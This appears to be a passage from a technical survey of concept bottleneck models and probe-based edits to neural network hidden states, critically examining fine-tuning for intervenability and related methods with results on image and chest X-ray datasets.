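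To see the second possibility in an extreme case, suppose the developer replaces the edema probe's weights with a random direction of length 5. Before any edit, the score along this direction is unrelated to whether an X-ray shows edema. She then corrects edema to its true value, with λ = 0.8 and the plain distance. The reading ends at 0.75 or higher for every X-ray with edema and at 0.25 or lower for every X-ray without it. The score now separates the two groups perfectly, and g only has to learn to use it. Corrections could therefore improve the predictions of a network that had never represented edema.

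A trained probe is seldom this bad. If the hidden state contains no information about a concept, training on enough examples leaves the probe's weights close to zero, so the search hardly changes the hidden state. More likely, the probe responds partly to the concept and partly to something that tends to occur with it.

Decoding would also help g in the published experiments. For the animals, half of the true attributes may be enough to identify the species. For the X-rays, the target is whether the image shows any finding. If the probe gives a finding a probability of 5%, again with |w| = 5, a correction to "absent" doesn't move the hidden state, because the probe already gives "absent" a probability of 95%. A correction to "present" does move it, and raises the finding's probability to 75%. If real X-rays seldom produce probabilities that high, g could often predict the target just by detecting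 that an edit had been made, without telling edema from a fracture.

Experiments on language models show that later layers can learn this kind of decoding. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report whether someone had added a concept's direction to their hidden state, and to name the concept. On 121 concepts outside the training data, the best model detected 95.5% of the edits and named the right concept in 71.2% of cases. It never reported an edit when there was none. Before fine-tuning, no model detected more than 8.1% of the edits.

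Their models were explicitly trained to report edits, whereas g in an X-ray network would learn to detect them only if that helped to predict the target. The experiment also shows that such decoding can be specific to the directions used in training. One model, trained on edits along mean differences, detected 91% of edits along the weights of a logistic regression probe, whose direction was close to the mean difference (a cosine similarity of 0.86). It detected only 9% of edits along directions from linear discriminant analysis, which were much less similar (0.24), and none along random directions.

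### The case for greater reliance on concepts

Laguna and colleagues instead expect fine-tuning to make the network rely more on the concepts and to have a regularizing effect, discouraging overfitting and overconfidence.

Some of their results fit this reading. The fine-tuned networks gave better-calibrated probabilities on the artificial data and both X-ray datasets, and on the main X-ray dataset their uncorrected predictions were slightly better than the original network's. Learning only to detect edits would not obviously improve g's predictions on unedited X-rays. The extra labeled images don't easily explain the improvement either, because two other ways of fine-tuning on the same images didn't produce it.

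These results suggest that g came to rely more on the information the probe detects. A post hoc CBM, which predicts the target from the probe's outputs alone, improved the uncorrected X-ray predictions by a similar amount. But the probe may detect an enlarged heart as well as edema, so g could rely more on this information without relying more on edema itself. Training on altered hidden states may also reduce overconfidence regardless of what the alterations represent, as adding noise to a network's inputs can.

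Fine-tuning could also help by making g more robust to unusual hidden states. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of their models toward wrong answers to factual questions, the fine-tuned versions gave the wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. This was partly because strong edits made the original models produce garbled text, while the fine-tuned ones stayed fluent and followed the edit.

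*The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) describes what can happen without such training. Its text generators take a concept code, a list of numbers that specifies attributes such as sentiment and tense, and were trained only on codes computed from real text. Bing and Shao searched for codes that attribute classifiers would label with the requested values. The search succeeded, but the restaurant reviews generated from these codes matched the requested attributes only 41% to 47% of the time, compared with about 42.5% for guessing. Adding a penalty on codes unlike those from real text raised this to 57% for one model and 53% for another. The first search had no such penalty, so it was harsher than the edits considered here, and Bing and Shao improved the codes instead of retraining the generators on them. Still, the failure is a good reason to train g on edited hidden states before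 relying on it to use them.

### A test that would separate the explanations

Changing the concept without using the probe can tell these explanations apart. If fine-tuning has made g rely more on edema as h represents it, then g should respond more strongly than before when the X-ray itself changes from "no edema" to "edema". If g has only learned to decode edits, its response to real edema should stay about the same.

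Suppose the hidden state has two numbers. Real edema raises the first by 1 and leaves the second alone. The probe's weights are (1, 1), because the second number happened to correlate with edema in the probe's training set. The smallest edit that raises the probe's score by 1 is therefore (0.5, 0.5). The table shows how much the output of three versions of g would change:

| Version of g | Weights of g | Effect of the probe's edit | Effect of real edema |
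|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, relies more on edema | (2, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned, decodes the edit | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Both fine-tuned versions respond to the edit twice as strongly as the original, so an intervention curve could make them look equally successful. Only the version that relies more on edema also responds more to real edema. If fine-tuning makes the network less confident overall, it is safer to compare the ratio of real edema's effect to the edit's effect. This ratio is 2 in the first two rows and 1 in the last.

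For this test, the developer needs pairs of inputs that differ in the concept. For simple images, she could make the pairs by editing the raw input, which Skirzyński and colleagues distinguish from correcting a predicted concept. Their example is digitally enhancing faint dots on a robot until the concept detector picks them up. The main X-ray collection has 227,835 imaging studies of 65,379 patients, but Laguna and colleagues kept only one image per patient. She could search the images they left out for patients whose edema label changed between visits while their other labels stayed the same. Patients also change in other ways between visits, so she would have to average over many pairs and compare them with pairs in which no label changed.

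A second test measures how much decoding alone could achieve. Before fine-tuning, the developer reassigns the probe's directions, so that a correction to edema, for example, is applied along the direction for fracture. She keeps this assignment when she tests the network. Shi and colleagues shuffled their concept labels only after training, whereas shuffling before fine-tuning shows whether g can learn any match between concepts and directions that it is given. If corrections then help as much as they do with the right directions, the directions' original meaning contributed little. The test should use a target for which different findings call for different answers. The experiments by Laguna and colleagues include neither test.

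If g has learned to decode edits, it has done so for one particular probe and search, so a new probe, a different λ or a different distance could make the corrections less effective. The good results with the cosine distance don't rule this out, because Laguna and colleagues also used that distance during fine-tuning. A doctor might still not care which explanation is right if her corrections reliably improve the prediction, since a CBM's upper part also has to learn what each concept entry means.

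### What fine-tuning keeps and what it loses

Because h doesn't change, the probe reads the same concepts from the same hidden states as before. A hospital can keep using those hidden states for a second task, such as predicting the length of a patient's stay.

But the fine-tuned network can't be used to explain the original network's predictions. If the hospital wants to know whether edema influenced a prediction the original network made last year, correcting edema in the fine-tuned network won't show it, because g now uses the hidden state differently. High intervenability after fine-tuning shows that the training worked, but only the original network's intervenability is evidence about how that network used the concept. The developer should therefore keep a copy of the original g.

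Fine-tuning can also change individual answers without changing overall accuracy. Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, point out that two models can both be right 90% of the time and still disagree on 20% of cases. They insert a layer into a language model. The layer represents each 384-number hidden state by its similarity to 100 concepts, then rebuilds the hidden state from those similarities. This loses information, so they try to preserve the original model's behavior by training the upper part of the model to reproduce the vectors the original computes at each stage. Classifiers built on the resulting models gave the same answer as one built on the original for 93% to 99% of the texts.

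Bidusa and Markovitch also freeze the lower part. They get each concept's direction by running its name or description through that part, so retraining the lower part would change what the directions mean. They don't train on edited concepts, and they give a few examples as evidence that edits work. In one, reducing the "Economy" concept turned negative reviews that complained about prices into positive ones.

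A developer could combine the two approaches by replacing the first term of the fine-tuning objective with a penalty for departing from the original network's predictions on unedited inputs. This penalty requires no concept or target labels, so she could calculate it on any X-rays she has.

### Training other parts of the system

Laguna and colleagues leave the full version, which trains the network and the probe together, to future work. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes an older method, *interchange intervention training*, which trains a network to respond to edits made without a probe. The developer copies part of the hidden state from the network's run on one real input into its run on another, then adjusts the weights until the output matches what a chosen causal model predicts for that combination. In a tiny network that computes whether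 two statements are both true, a single update raised the share of swaps with the right output from 81.25% to 100%. *pyvene* (2024), a software library for editing hidden states, supports this kind of training for models such as GPT-2.

The copied values come from real inputs, so they don't contain artifacts of a search against a probe, and decoding is less of a concern. But the developer has to decide in advance which part of the hidden state should hold the concept, and has to know the right answer for each combination, such as one patient's X-ray with another patient's edema. Fine-tuning for intervenability doesn't need answers for such combinations, because it corrects each image to its own true concepts and uses its own true target.

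Even when swaps succeed, the concept may still reach the output by another route. *InterpBench* (2024) reports that parts of the network that were never swapped in training can still affect the answer. In an X-ray network, g might respond to the edited edema signal and still use an unedited copy elsewhere. *InterpBench* uses a stricter training method that also swaps the parts that are supposed to be irrelevant and penalizes any change in the output.

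More recent methods keep the network fixed and train the components that edit its hidden state. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) adds an encoder that reads concepts from an image generator's hidden state and a decoder that turns them back into a hidden state, and trains both on edited concepts. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) learns a reversible map from a language model's hidden state to new coordinates. It copies some of these coordinates from a prompt with a feature to a prompt without it, converts the result back into a hidden state, and adjusts the map until the model's output shows the feature.

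If the network is unchanged, it behaves the same as before when no edit is applied. But training an edit on the output has a risk similar to that of decoding, because training may produce an edit that pushes the model straight to the desired answer without changing the concept. A test of the edit would therefore have to include outputs not used in its training.

*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) suggests a smaller change that would also suit fine-tuning g. One of its training options makes several random corrections to each example at every step and averages the loss over them, to make the predictor respond better to corrections. With stored edits, this would require only a few more runs of g per step and no new searches.

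## Other ways to make a trained network accept concept corrections

Fine-tuning for intervenability requires searching for an edited hidden state at every training step and again for every correction. Laguna and colleagues compared it with multitask tuning, appending the concepts to the hidden state, and a post hoc CBM. These alternatives were generally less effective, but two need no search, and other researchers have since built on the post hoc CBM.

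### Adding a concept loss

*Multitask tuning* trains the network and the probe together to minimize

ℓ(g(h(x)), y) + α L(q(h(x)), c)

Here α sets the weight of the concept loss, and Laguna and colleagues used α = 1. Training changes h, g and q, but a correction still enters through a search for z'.

The concept loss makes the concepts easier to read. On the artificial data, it raised the average AUROC of a linear probe from 0.716 to 0.784. But g may still not use the information q reads, and it is never trained on edited hidden states.

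A developer who doesn't need to preserve the old hidden states could use multitask tuning to make the concepts readable, then freeze h and fine-tune g on edited hidden states. Laguna and colleagues tested the two methods only separately.

### Giving g the concepts directly

*Appending* leaves h frozen and retrains g with the concept values as extra inputs. On the artificial data, the layer after the cut then has 286 inputs instead of 256. To correct edema, a doctor enters 0 or 1 for it. Concepts she hasn't entered stay at 0.5, which stands for "unknown".

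As in a CBM, g receives exactly the value the doctor enters, and the hidden state is always one that a real input produced. But that hidden state still contains whatever led the network to miss the edema, so g has to weigh the correction against it. The network also makes no concept predictions, so the doctor can't see which concepts it got wrong unless the developer adds a probe.

To prepare g for unknown values, Laguna and colleagues randomly replaced true values with 0.5 during training, with a probability of 0.5. When nobody has made a correction, all the values g receives are unknown. If the replacement happened independently for each concept, all 13 findings would be unknown in only one X-ray in 8,192, or about 100 times in the 810,000 cases that make up 150 passes through 5,400 X-rays. With 85 animal attributes, such a case would practically never occur. A simple remedy would be to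 hide all the concepts in a fixed share of the training cases.

### Replacing g with a predictor that sees only concepts

A post hoc CBM keeps h but discards g. The developer trains a probe to read the concepts from the hidden state, then trains a new predictor whose only input is the probe's output. To make a correction, the doctor overwrites an entry in that output and runs the new predictor again.

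Yuksekgonul and colleagues find a direction v for each concept by training a linear classifier on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. These images don't have to come from the network's training data. For a skin cancer classifier, they took eight concepts, such as "irregular streaks", from a separate collection. The concept's reading is v·z / |v|², and the new predictor is a weighted sum of the readings. A penalty pushes most of the predictor's weights to zero, so a person can inspect the ones that remain.

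These readings, like the unbounded scores in some of Koh and colleagues' bird classifiers, have no fixed value for "present", so the developer has to choose one. Laguna and colleagues train the probe to match labels of 0 and 1, so the doctor can enter those values directly.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method can also use CLIP's encoding of a word such as "stripes" as the concept direction, which requires no labeled images. This works only if h is CLIP's image encoder, because other networks don't represent images in the same space as CLIP's text encodings.

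*Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) removed this restriction. GPT-3 lists concepts for each class, and CLIP scores every training image on each concept. For each concept, the method then adjusts a direction in the network's hidden layer until its readings rise and fall with CLIP's scores. It standardizes and cubes both sets of numbers before comparing them, so images that show the concept strongly count most. It drops any concept whose readings match CLIP's scores too poorly. The resulting model was 72.0% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the original network. Oikarinen and colleagues still recommend methods that use labeled concepts for specialized fields such as medicine, where CLIP is less reliable.

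They also show how to correct the model's prediction for a single image. Their model labeled a picture of a strainer "poke bonnet", a type of hat, and its reading for "a hat" was 2.70. Setting the reading to 0 changed the label to "strainer". But the readings are standardized, so 0 means the image is as hat-like as the average training image. A user who wanted to say "certainly no hat" might need to enter a negative number.

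Such a correction helps only if a wrong concept reading caused the mistake. When the readings were right but the predictor weighted them badly, Oikarinen and colleagues changed the weights for all images. For example, after the model misclassified a grasshopper as a cricket, they corrected the prediction by making "a green color" count more toward "grasshopper" and less toward "cricket". Five such edits corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and made 17 correct ones wrong. If the model has no concept that separates two classes, neither approach is enough.

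### Adding a path around the concepts

A predictor that sees only concepts loses any other information in the hidden state. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' *hybrid* post hoc CBM restores it by computing each class's score as

f(q(z)) + r(z)

Here f is the predictor trained on the concepts and r is a second linear predictor that sees the whole hidden state. They train f first, then freeze it and train r to make up for what f gets wrong. This recovered most of the lost accuracy:

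| Images and source of concepts | Original network | Post hoc CBM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, labeled images | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10, CLIP text | 88.8% | 83.3% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-100, labeled images | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP text | 70.1% | 60.0% | 69.1% |
| Birds, labeled images | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |

The loss was largest on CIFAR-100, probably because the 170 labeled concepts were too few to tell its 100 classes apart.

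A correction changes f(q(z)) but not r(z). Suppose an X-ray gets −1 from f and −4 from r, and a positive total means "finding". Correcting edema from 0 to 1 adds 3 to f's score. The plain post hoc CBM's score rises from −1 to 2, which changes its answer to "finding", but the hybrid's total rises from −5 to −2, so its answer stays the same. In the hybrid, the correction has to outweigh r, which still relies on the hidden state from which the probe misread edema.

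When no one corrects the concepts, r seems to do little harm. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, r changed the answer mostly when f was unsure and probably wrong. They warn that r may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

Their tests of global edits, which change the weights for all images, show that r can weaken a change to the concept part. In ten tasks, the training images of one class contained something misleading, such as a dog in every picture of a table. Removing the misleading concept's weight and scaling up the remaining ones raised the plain model's accuracy from 65.6% to 75.0%, but the hybrid's only from 65.7% to 71.3%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that r still used information about the dog. In a second test, 30 volunteers chose which concepts to remove, and the two models improved by almost the same amount (9.9 and 9.4 points), so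 r doesn't always weaken an edit much. Neither test shows how well corrections to single images work.

### Letting a correction change related concepts

In an ordinary CBM, correcting the entry for edema does not change the entry for an enlarged heart, even if the two usually occur together. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* adds a model of such correlations to a trained CBM. It models the concept scores with a multivariate normal distribution. The CBM's existing predictions supply the means, and a small new module supplies the covariances, which describe how the scores vary together. Training fits only this module, using images with concept and target labels.

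If the doctor sets the edema score to s, the expected heart score becomes

m_heart + (k / v_edema)(s − m_edema)

Here m_heart and m_edema are the original predictions, v_edema is the variance of the edema score, and k is the covariance of the two scores. Suppose the CBM predicts −2 for edema and −1 for the heart, the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.3. Setting the probability of edema to 95%, which is a score of 2.9, raises the heart score by about 1.5 and its probability from 27% to 62%. Setting edema to 99.9% would raise the heart probability to 84%. The probability chosen to mean "present" therefore affects the other concepts too, although in the paper's tests on bird photographs, there was almost no difference between 95% and values closer to 1.

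The pseudoinverse edit, by contrast, can hold the heart score fixed. Letting the score change makes sense if the doctor hasn't checked the heart. If she has, she should enter her finding for the heart too, so that the correlation can't change it.

Training the module took about 12 minutes, compared with two hours for the CBM. Accuracy without corrections rose from 67.4% to 68.4%. The area under the intervention curve, scaled so that 1 is perfect, rose from 0.955 to 0.968 when the most uncertain concepts were corrected first, and from 0.893 to 0.908 when concepts were corrected in random order.

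Making random corrections during training took much longer, nearly four hours, compared with two and a quarter hours to train a similar model with correlations from scratch. Making the random corrections raised the area to 0.970 when uncertain concepts were corrected first, but in random order the area was only 0.885, below that of the unmodified CBM. The paper's text describes this version as better than the CBM in random order too, but its table shows the opposite.

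The experiments used only the bird photographs, where all images of a species share the same concept labels. One corrected attribute can therefore reveal a lot about the others, and the module may help less with chest findings that vary from patient to patient. But switching the module off restores the CBM's original predictions exactly. The paper suggests that this could matter in healthcare, where a regulator may have approved the original model.

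### Correcting a fault for every input

*Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a CBM only as a temporary tool to repair a black-box network. Its method, CBM-HNMU, has four steps.

1. Find classes that the network often confuses on validation images, such as sword lily and bougainvillea.
2. Build a small CBM that imitates the network's outputs for those classes. An automatic method extracts the image features that the network's hidden layer responds to, and CLIP matches them to concepts written by ChatGPT. A linear layer then learns to reproduce the network's scores from the concepts.
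3. Add up how much each concept lowered the score of the right class or raised the score of a wrong one. Set the weights of the most harmful concepts to zero.
4. Train the original network to match the corrected CBM on the confused classes and its own earlier predictions on the others.

In the flower example, one harmful concept was a "prominent spadix in the center of the flower", which both species appeared to have. After the repair, the importance of the matching image feature fell from 0.11 to 0.05, and the network labeled the sword lily correctly.

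Xiong and colleagues tested six networks on flowers, birds and aircraft, and three of them also on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy rose in all 24 comparisons, by 0.17 to 2.64 percentage points. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10, where one network went from 80.9% to 83.6%.

Choosing harmful concepts to remove explains only part of the improvement. In six of these comparisons, Xiong and colleagues also removed concepts at random. On average, this raised accuracy by 0.30 points, compared with 0.72 for the chosen concepts. The rest of the procedure, including the extra training on validation images, may account for the gain from random removal. They also tried removing different numbers of concepts and reported the best result. If they used the test images to pick the best number, this could exaggerate gains this small.

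CBM-HNMU changes the network for all inputs, so a doctor can't use it to correct a concept for a single X-ray. A developer could still use it to fix a systematic fault, but she should do this before training a probe for individual corrections, because the fix may change the hidden states.

### Choosing a method

If the network must stay unchanged, editing through a probe is the natural choice, but the developer should first check whether it improves predictions without fine-tuning. A post hoc CBM is simpler to use when the concepts capture nearly everything the target depends on. When they don't, fine-tuning g on edited hidden states keeps the other information. Unlike the hybrid's separate path, it also lets the whole upper part of the network respond to the correction.

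| Method | Labels needed | What happens to the original network | Corrects single inputs? | Keeps information outside the concepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing through a probe | Concepts, on a small set | Unchanged | Yes | Yes |
| Editing with fine-tuned g | Concepts and targets, on a small set | h stays, g changes | Yes | Yes |
| Multitask tuning | Concepts and targets, on a small set | h and g change | Yes, through a probe | Yes |
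| Appending | Concepts and targets, on a small set | h stays, g changes and takes extra inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Post hoc CBM | Targets, plus concept examples or text descriptions | h stays, a new predictor replaces g | Yes | No, apart from leakage |
| Hybrid post hoc CBM | Same as post hoc CBM | h stays, two new predictors replace g | Yes, but r doesn't respond | Yes |
| Post hoc stochastic CBM | Concepts and targets | Starts from a CBM, which stays intact | Yes, and related concepts change too | No, apart from leakage |
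| CBM-HNMU | Targets only | Design stays, weights change | No | Yes |

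## Experimental results for edited networks and bottleneck models

The main evidence for editing networks through probes comes from Laguna and colleagues, who compared edited networks with bottleneck models on seven datasets: one artificial, four of everyday photographs and two of chest X-rays. Fine-tuning made the networks respond better to corrections on all seven, and on some the edited networks did better than a bottleneck model. But on most of the datasets, the true concepts are almost enough to predict the label, which limits what the improvement shows.

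### Six models, ten seeds

Laguna and colleagues compared a black-box network that accepts corrections through a linear probe with five alternatives: the same network fine-tuned for intervenability, a CBM with both parts trained together, a post hoc CBM, and two simpler kinds of fine-tuning, multitask tuning and appending. They ran every experiment ten times with different random seeds. For the artificial data, they also generated a new dataset for each run.

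For the animal, bird and X-ray datasets, all the models use ResNet-18, a standard image network, with four more layers on top. It starts from random weights. The CBM has its concept layer at the point where the other networks are edited. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the lower part of the network comes from Stable Diffusion, and there is no CBM to compare with.

The CBM was trained with far more concept labels than the other methods. It used the whole training set, which had about 22,400 labeled animal pictures and 43,400 labeled X-rays. The probe and the fine-tuning used a smaller set of about 7,500 animal pictures and 5,400 X-rays. However, the fine-tuned networks were trained on the targets from both the training set and the smaller set, while the CBM was trained only on those from the training set.

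Laguna and colleagues plot the effect of correcting random concepts to their true values, but give exact figures only for predictions without corrections. Their curves depend only on how a model ranks the examples, so a network can't improve its curve just by becoming uniformly less confident.

The table gives the average AUROC for the target when nobody makes a correction:

| Model | Artificial data, all concepts known | Animals | CIFAR-10 | Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) |
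|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.686 | 0.996 | 0.879 | 0.789 |
| Fine-tuned for intervenability | 0.695 | 0.996 | 0.873 | 0.808 |
| CBM | 0.713 | 0.988 | – | 0.765 |
| Post hoc CBM | 0.707 | 0.996 | 0.888 | 0.801 |
| Multitask tuning | 0.687 | 0.997 | 0.870 | 0.785 |
| Appending | 0.682 | 0.996 | 0.876 | 0.773 |

### Artificial data with all the concepts

To make the artificial data, Laguna and colleagues drew 1,500 random numbers for each example and fed them into a small network with random weights, which produced 30 scores. Each concept is 1 if its score is above that concept's median. A second random network turned the 30 concepts into one score, and the target is 1 if that score is above its median. The target therefore depends on the input only through the 30 concepts, as a CBM assumes.

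Corrections improved the untuned network's predictions, but much less than the CBM's. After fine-tuning, the network's curves were comparable to the CBM's, and the post hoc CBM performed only slightly worse.

Without corrections, the models differ little compared with the variation between runs, which has a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05. Some of that variation arises because the random datasets differ in how hard they are for every model. Comparing the models on each dataset separately would show more clearly whether the CBM's lead of 0.027 over the black box is real.

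It isn't surprising that corrections work well here, since the 30 concepts fully determine the target and the network needs no other information from its hidden state. The result shows that fine-tuning can teach an ordinary network to use concept values it was never trained to produce, but not that the network can combine those values with other information.

### Artificial data with most concepts hidden

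The second version of the dataset tests this. The first random network now produces 120 concepts, all of which affect the target, but only 30 of them have labels. The CBM has to predict the target from those 30, while a black-box network can also use whatever it has learned about the other 90.

Suppose, for simplicity, that all 120 concepts contribute equally and independently to the target's score. The 30 labeled ones would then account for a quarter of its variance. A predictor given the correct values of those 30 would get the target right only about two-thirds of the time, whereas one given all 120 could get it right every time.

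The black-box networks outperformed the CBM on this data, and still did after fine-tuning, which made corrections more effective. The corrected concepts no longer determine the answer, so a network has to combine them with what its hidden state contains about the hidden concepts. This dataset is therefore a stronger test than any of the photograph or X-ray datasets, and its results are the best evidence that editing can offer something a CBM can't.

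Corrections made the post hoc CBM worse. Laguna and colleagues suggest leakage as a possible reason. The model's predictor receives only 30 probabilities, but these can also contain information about the other 90 concepts. For example, if a hidden concept tends to raise a labeled concept's probability from 0.6 to 0.7, the predictor can learn to treat 0.7 as evidence of the hidden concept. Replacing the probability with 1 corrects the labeled concept but removes that evidence. The hybrid post hoc CBM made slightly better predictions on average, but its curves were no steeper.

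Multitask tuning and appending also did poorly. Correcting these networks improved predictions less than correcting the untuned network did, and some corrections made predictions worse. This is odd for appending, because that network has all the information the fine-tuned network has. The cause may be that its training rarely included examples with every value unknown. A better-tuned version would be a useful comparison.

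The artificial data is still much simpler than an X-ray. Every concept is present in half the examples, and the labels contain no errors. The result also does not show whether fine-tuning made g rely on the concepts as h represents them or taught it to decode the edits, because either would let g combine the 30 corrections with the rest of the hidden state.

### Animals and birds

On the animal pictures, corrections helped the untuned network, and they greatly helped the CBM and the post hoc CBM. After fine-tuning, the network did better than the CBM. The results were similar when Laguna and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with Inception, another image network.

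An AUROC of 0.996 leaves almost no room for improvement, so the area under the precision-recall curve is more informative. Without corrections, it was 0.926 for the black box, 0.925 after fine-tuning and 0.892 for the CBM. Fine-tuning for corrections therefore barely changed performance here, while building the concepts into the network lowered it.

On the bird photographs, which have 112 concepts and 200 species, the CBM did very well. Corrections helped the untuned network somewhat and the fine-tuned one considerably more. The post hoc CBM responded less well to corrections than the fine-tuned network, and without corrections both were visibly worse than the original network. Laguna and colleagues attribute this drop in performance to a weak association between the concepts and the hidden state. The association may be weak because the network started from random weights and learned from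 only part of a collection of 11,788 photographs. A network pretrained on millions of images might lose less performance.

Because all images of a species share one list of attributes in both datasets, a correction describes the species, regardless of what the photograph shows. Six well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to tell up to 64 species apart, and eight are enough for 256. Random questions are less efficient, but filling in 40 of the 85 animal attributes from the list still more or less identifies the species.

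An improvement on these datasets shows that the network can identify a species from its list of attributes. A person looking at a photograph would supply different information. If a bear is standing in a river, its claws may be under water, so she could not report them. She may also disagree with the list about whether that bear looks fierce.

Comparing the edited network with a lookup table would show how much the photograph contributes. For each test image, the table would ignore the photograph and choose the species whose attribute list best matches the corrected attributes. If the table does as well as the edited network after 40 corrections, the network adds nothing to the information in the corrections. The early part of the curve is a better test of whether the network combines the photograph with the corrections, because a few attributes still leave many species possible.

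### Photographs with labels from CLIP

CLIP supplied the concept labels for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Corrections helped the untuned networks on CIFAR-10, and the fine-tuned networks responded to them better than the other methods did on both datasets.

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning lowered the AUROC without corrections from 0.879 to 0.873. The standard deviations across runs were 0.001 and 0.003, so this small loss is probably real. The post hoc CBM improved to 0.888. A developer who expects few corrections would do better with the post hoc CBM on this dataset, although it responds less well to corrections.

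Here too, the corrections may contain much of the answer. CLIP assigned the "true" concept values, and it is good at recognizing everyday objects, so its 143 yes-or-no labels for an image probably carry much of its information about the class. Supplying them to the network is similar to supplying the predictions of a second, stronger model. For ImageNet, Laguna and colleagues also chose the 100 concepts partly because they were strongly associated with the target.

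These experiments show that the method works on a large pretrained network without human labels, but not that it would work with corrections from people, who would sometimes disagree with CLIP.

### Chest X-rays

The two X-ray collections are MIMIC-CXR, the main one, from a hospital in Boston, and CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital, which supplied 49,408 X-rays.

Corrections to the untuned networks did not improve predictions on either collection. They did after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned network predicted better and responded better to corrections than the CBM. Corrections to the post hoc CBM helped slightly, had no effect or did harm, and the hybrid version was no better.

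The contrast is the strongest in the comparison, and the X-ray data are the closest of these datasets to the use Laguna and colleagues intend. But a simple rule determines the target from the concepts.

#### How "No Finding" gets its label

The target in both collections is a label called "No Finding". It comes from the same program that extracted the concept labels from radiologists' reports, which is described in *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019). The program searches each report for mentions of 12 conditions, such as edema and fracture, and of support devices such as pacemakers. It classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. The program marks a report "No Finding" if none of the 12 conditions is positive or uncertain, even if the report mentions support devices.

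Laguna and colleagues use the 12 conditions and support devices as their 13 concepts, and they exclude every image with an uncertain label. Each remaining image counts as having a finding if at least one of the 12 conditions is present, so the target can be worked out from the concepts without looking at the X-ray.

A single correction can be enough to determine the target. In the full CheXpert collection, the program labeled lung opacity as present in 49% of the studies, and setting that concept to "present" would determine the target for all of those.

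The chance that random corrections determine the target depends on how many conditions the patient has. If a patient has three of the 12 conditions, six random corrections among the 13 concepts include at least one of the three 88% of the time. If the patient has only one condition, they include it 46% of the time. When every correction is "absent", the target is less certain, but each correction makes "No Finding" more likely.

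An improvement after corrections therefore shows only that g has learned to output "finding" when an edit adds any condition to the hidden state. A doctor would want much more from a model that helps with a diagnosis.

#### What the rule means for the comparison

The rule makes some of the results harder to explain. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the untuned networks may not rely strongly on the concepts, even though the target is defined entirely by them. One possible explanation is that a network can learn to detect that a chest looks abnormal without identifying the specific condition. Adding edema to its hidden state along the probe's direction might then have little effect on the general signs of illness that it uses.

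The fine-tuned network's lead over the CBM is also puzzling. Once all 13 entries are correct, a CBM whose upper part has learned the rule ranks every X-ray correctly, so no other model can beat it. Any lead must come from cases with few or no corrections, or from a CBM that had not learned the rule properly. Training the CBM's two parts separately gave similar curves on MIMIC-CXR, so joint training doesn't seem to be the cause.

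The X-ray concept labels determine the target completely, so missing concepts cannot explain why corrections failed to help the post hoc CBM, although Laguna and colleagues compare its behavior with the results on the artificial data that had 90 hidden concepts. A more likely cause is that its predictor learned from the probe's readings, which may seldom have come close to 1 for rare findings. Correcting a finding to "present" would then give the predictor a value it had hardly ever seen.

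The improvement without corrections is easier to trust, because the test uses no true concept values. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC on MIMIC-CXR from 0.789 to 0.808, with standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.007 across runs. The post hoc CBM reached 0.801 without training on edits, so the edits may account for only part of the improvement.

#### Errors that the labels share

The labels also contain mistakes. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which a radiologist labeled 687 MIMIC-CXR reports by hand and marked 30 of them "No Finding". The labeling program gave that label to 26 of the 30, but also to about 42 others, so its precision was only 38%. The sample deliberately included many reports with disease, which makes the precision lower than it would be in everyday use.

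The concepts and the target used to test corrections come from the same reading of the same report, so they can share errors. If the program overlooks a fracture and finds nothing else, it records "fracture" as absent and "No Finding" as the target. The "true" correction then agrees with the "true" target even though both are wrong. A doctor who noticed the fracture and entered it would move the prediction to "finding", and the test would count this as an error.

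A fairer test would use a target not derived from the concepts, such as whether the patient later needed intensive care. Correcting edema or an enlarged heart could then improve the prediction only through that finding's real connection with the outcome. The findings would also leave much of the outcome unexplained, as the 30 labeled concepts do in the harder artificial dataset.

### Better probabilities

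Besides ranking examples well, a useful model should give realistic probabilities. If it gives 100 patients a 70% chance of having a particular finding, about 70 of them should have it. Laguna and colleagues checked this by grouping predictions by probability and comparing each group's average with the actual frequency. On the artificial data and both X-ray collections, the fine-tuned network's probabilities were closer to the actual frequencies than those of the black box and the CBM.

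The Brier scores, where lower is better, agree:

| Model | Artificial data, all concepts known | Animals | CIFAR-10 | Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.460 | 0.199 | 0.920 | 0.444 |
| Fine-tuned for intervenability | 0.285 | 0.195 | 0.902 | 0.314 |
| CBM | 0.410 | 0.234 | – | 0.427 |
| Post hoc CBM | 0.285 | 0.170 | 0.624 | 0.301 |
| Multitask tuning | 0.471 | 0.178 | 0.890 | 0.450 |
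| Appending | 0.470 | 0.170 | 0.896 | 0.459 |

The post hoc CBM scored at least as well as the fine-tuned network in every column, so a developer can get this benefit without searching for edits. A developer who only wants realistic probabilities can also shrink the black box's scores by a constant fitted on held-out examples, which leaves its ranking and therefore its AUROC unchanged. The comparison doesn't include this simpler method.

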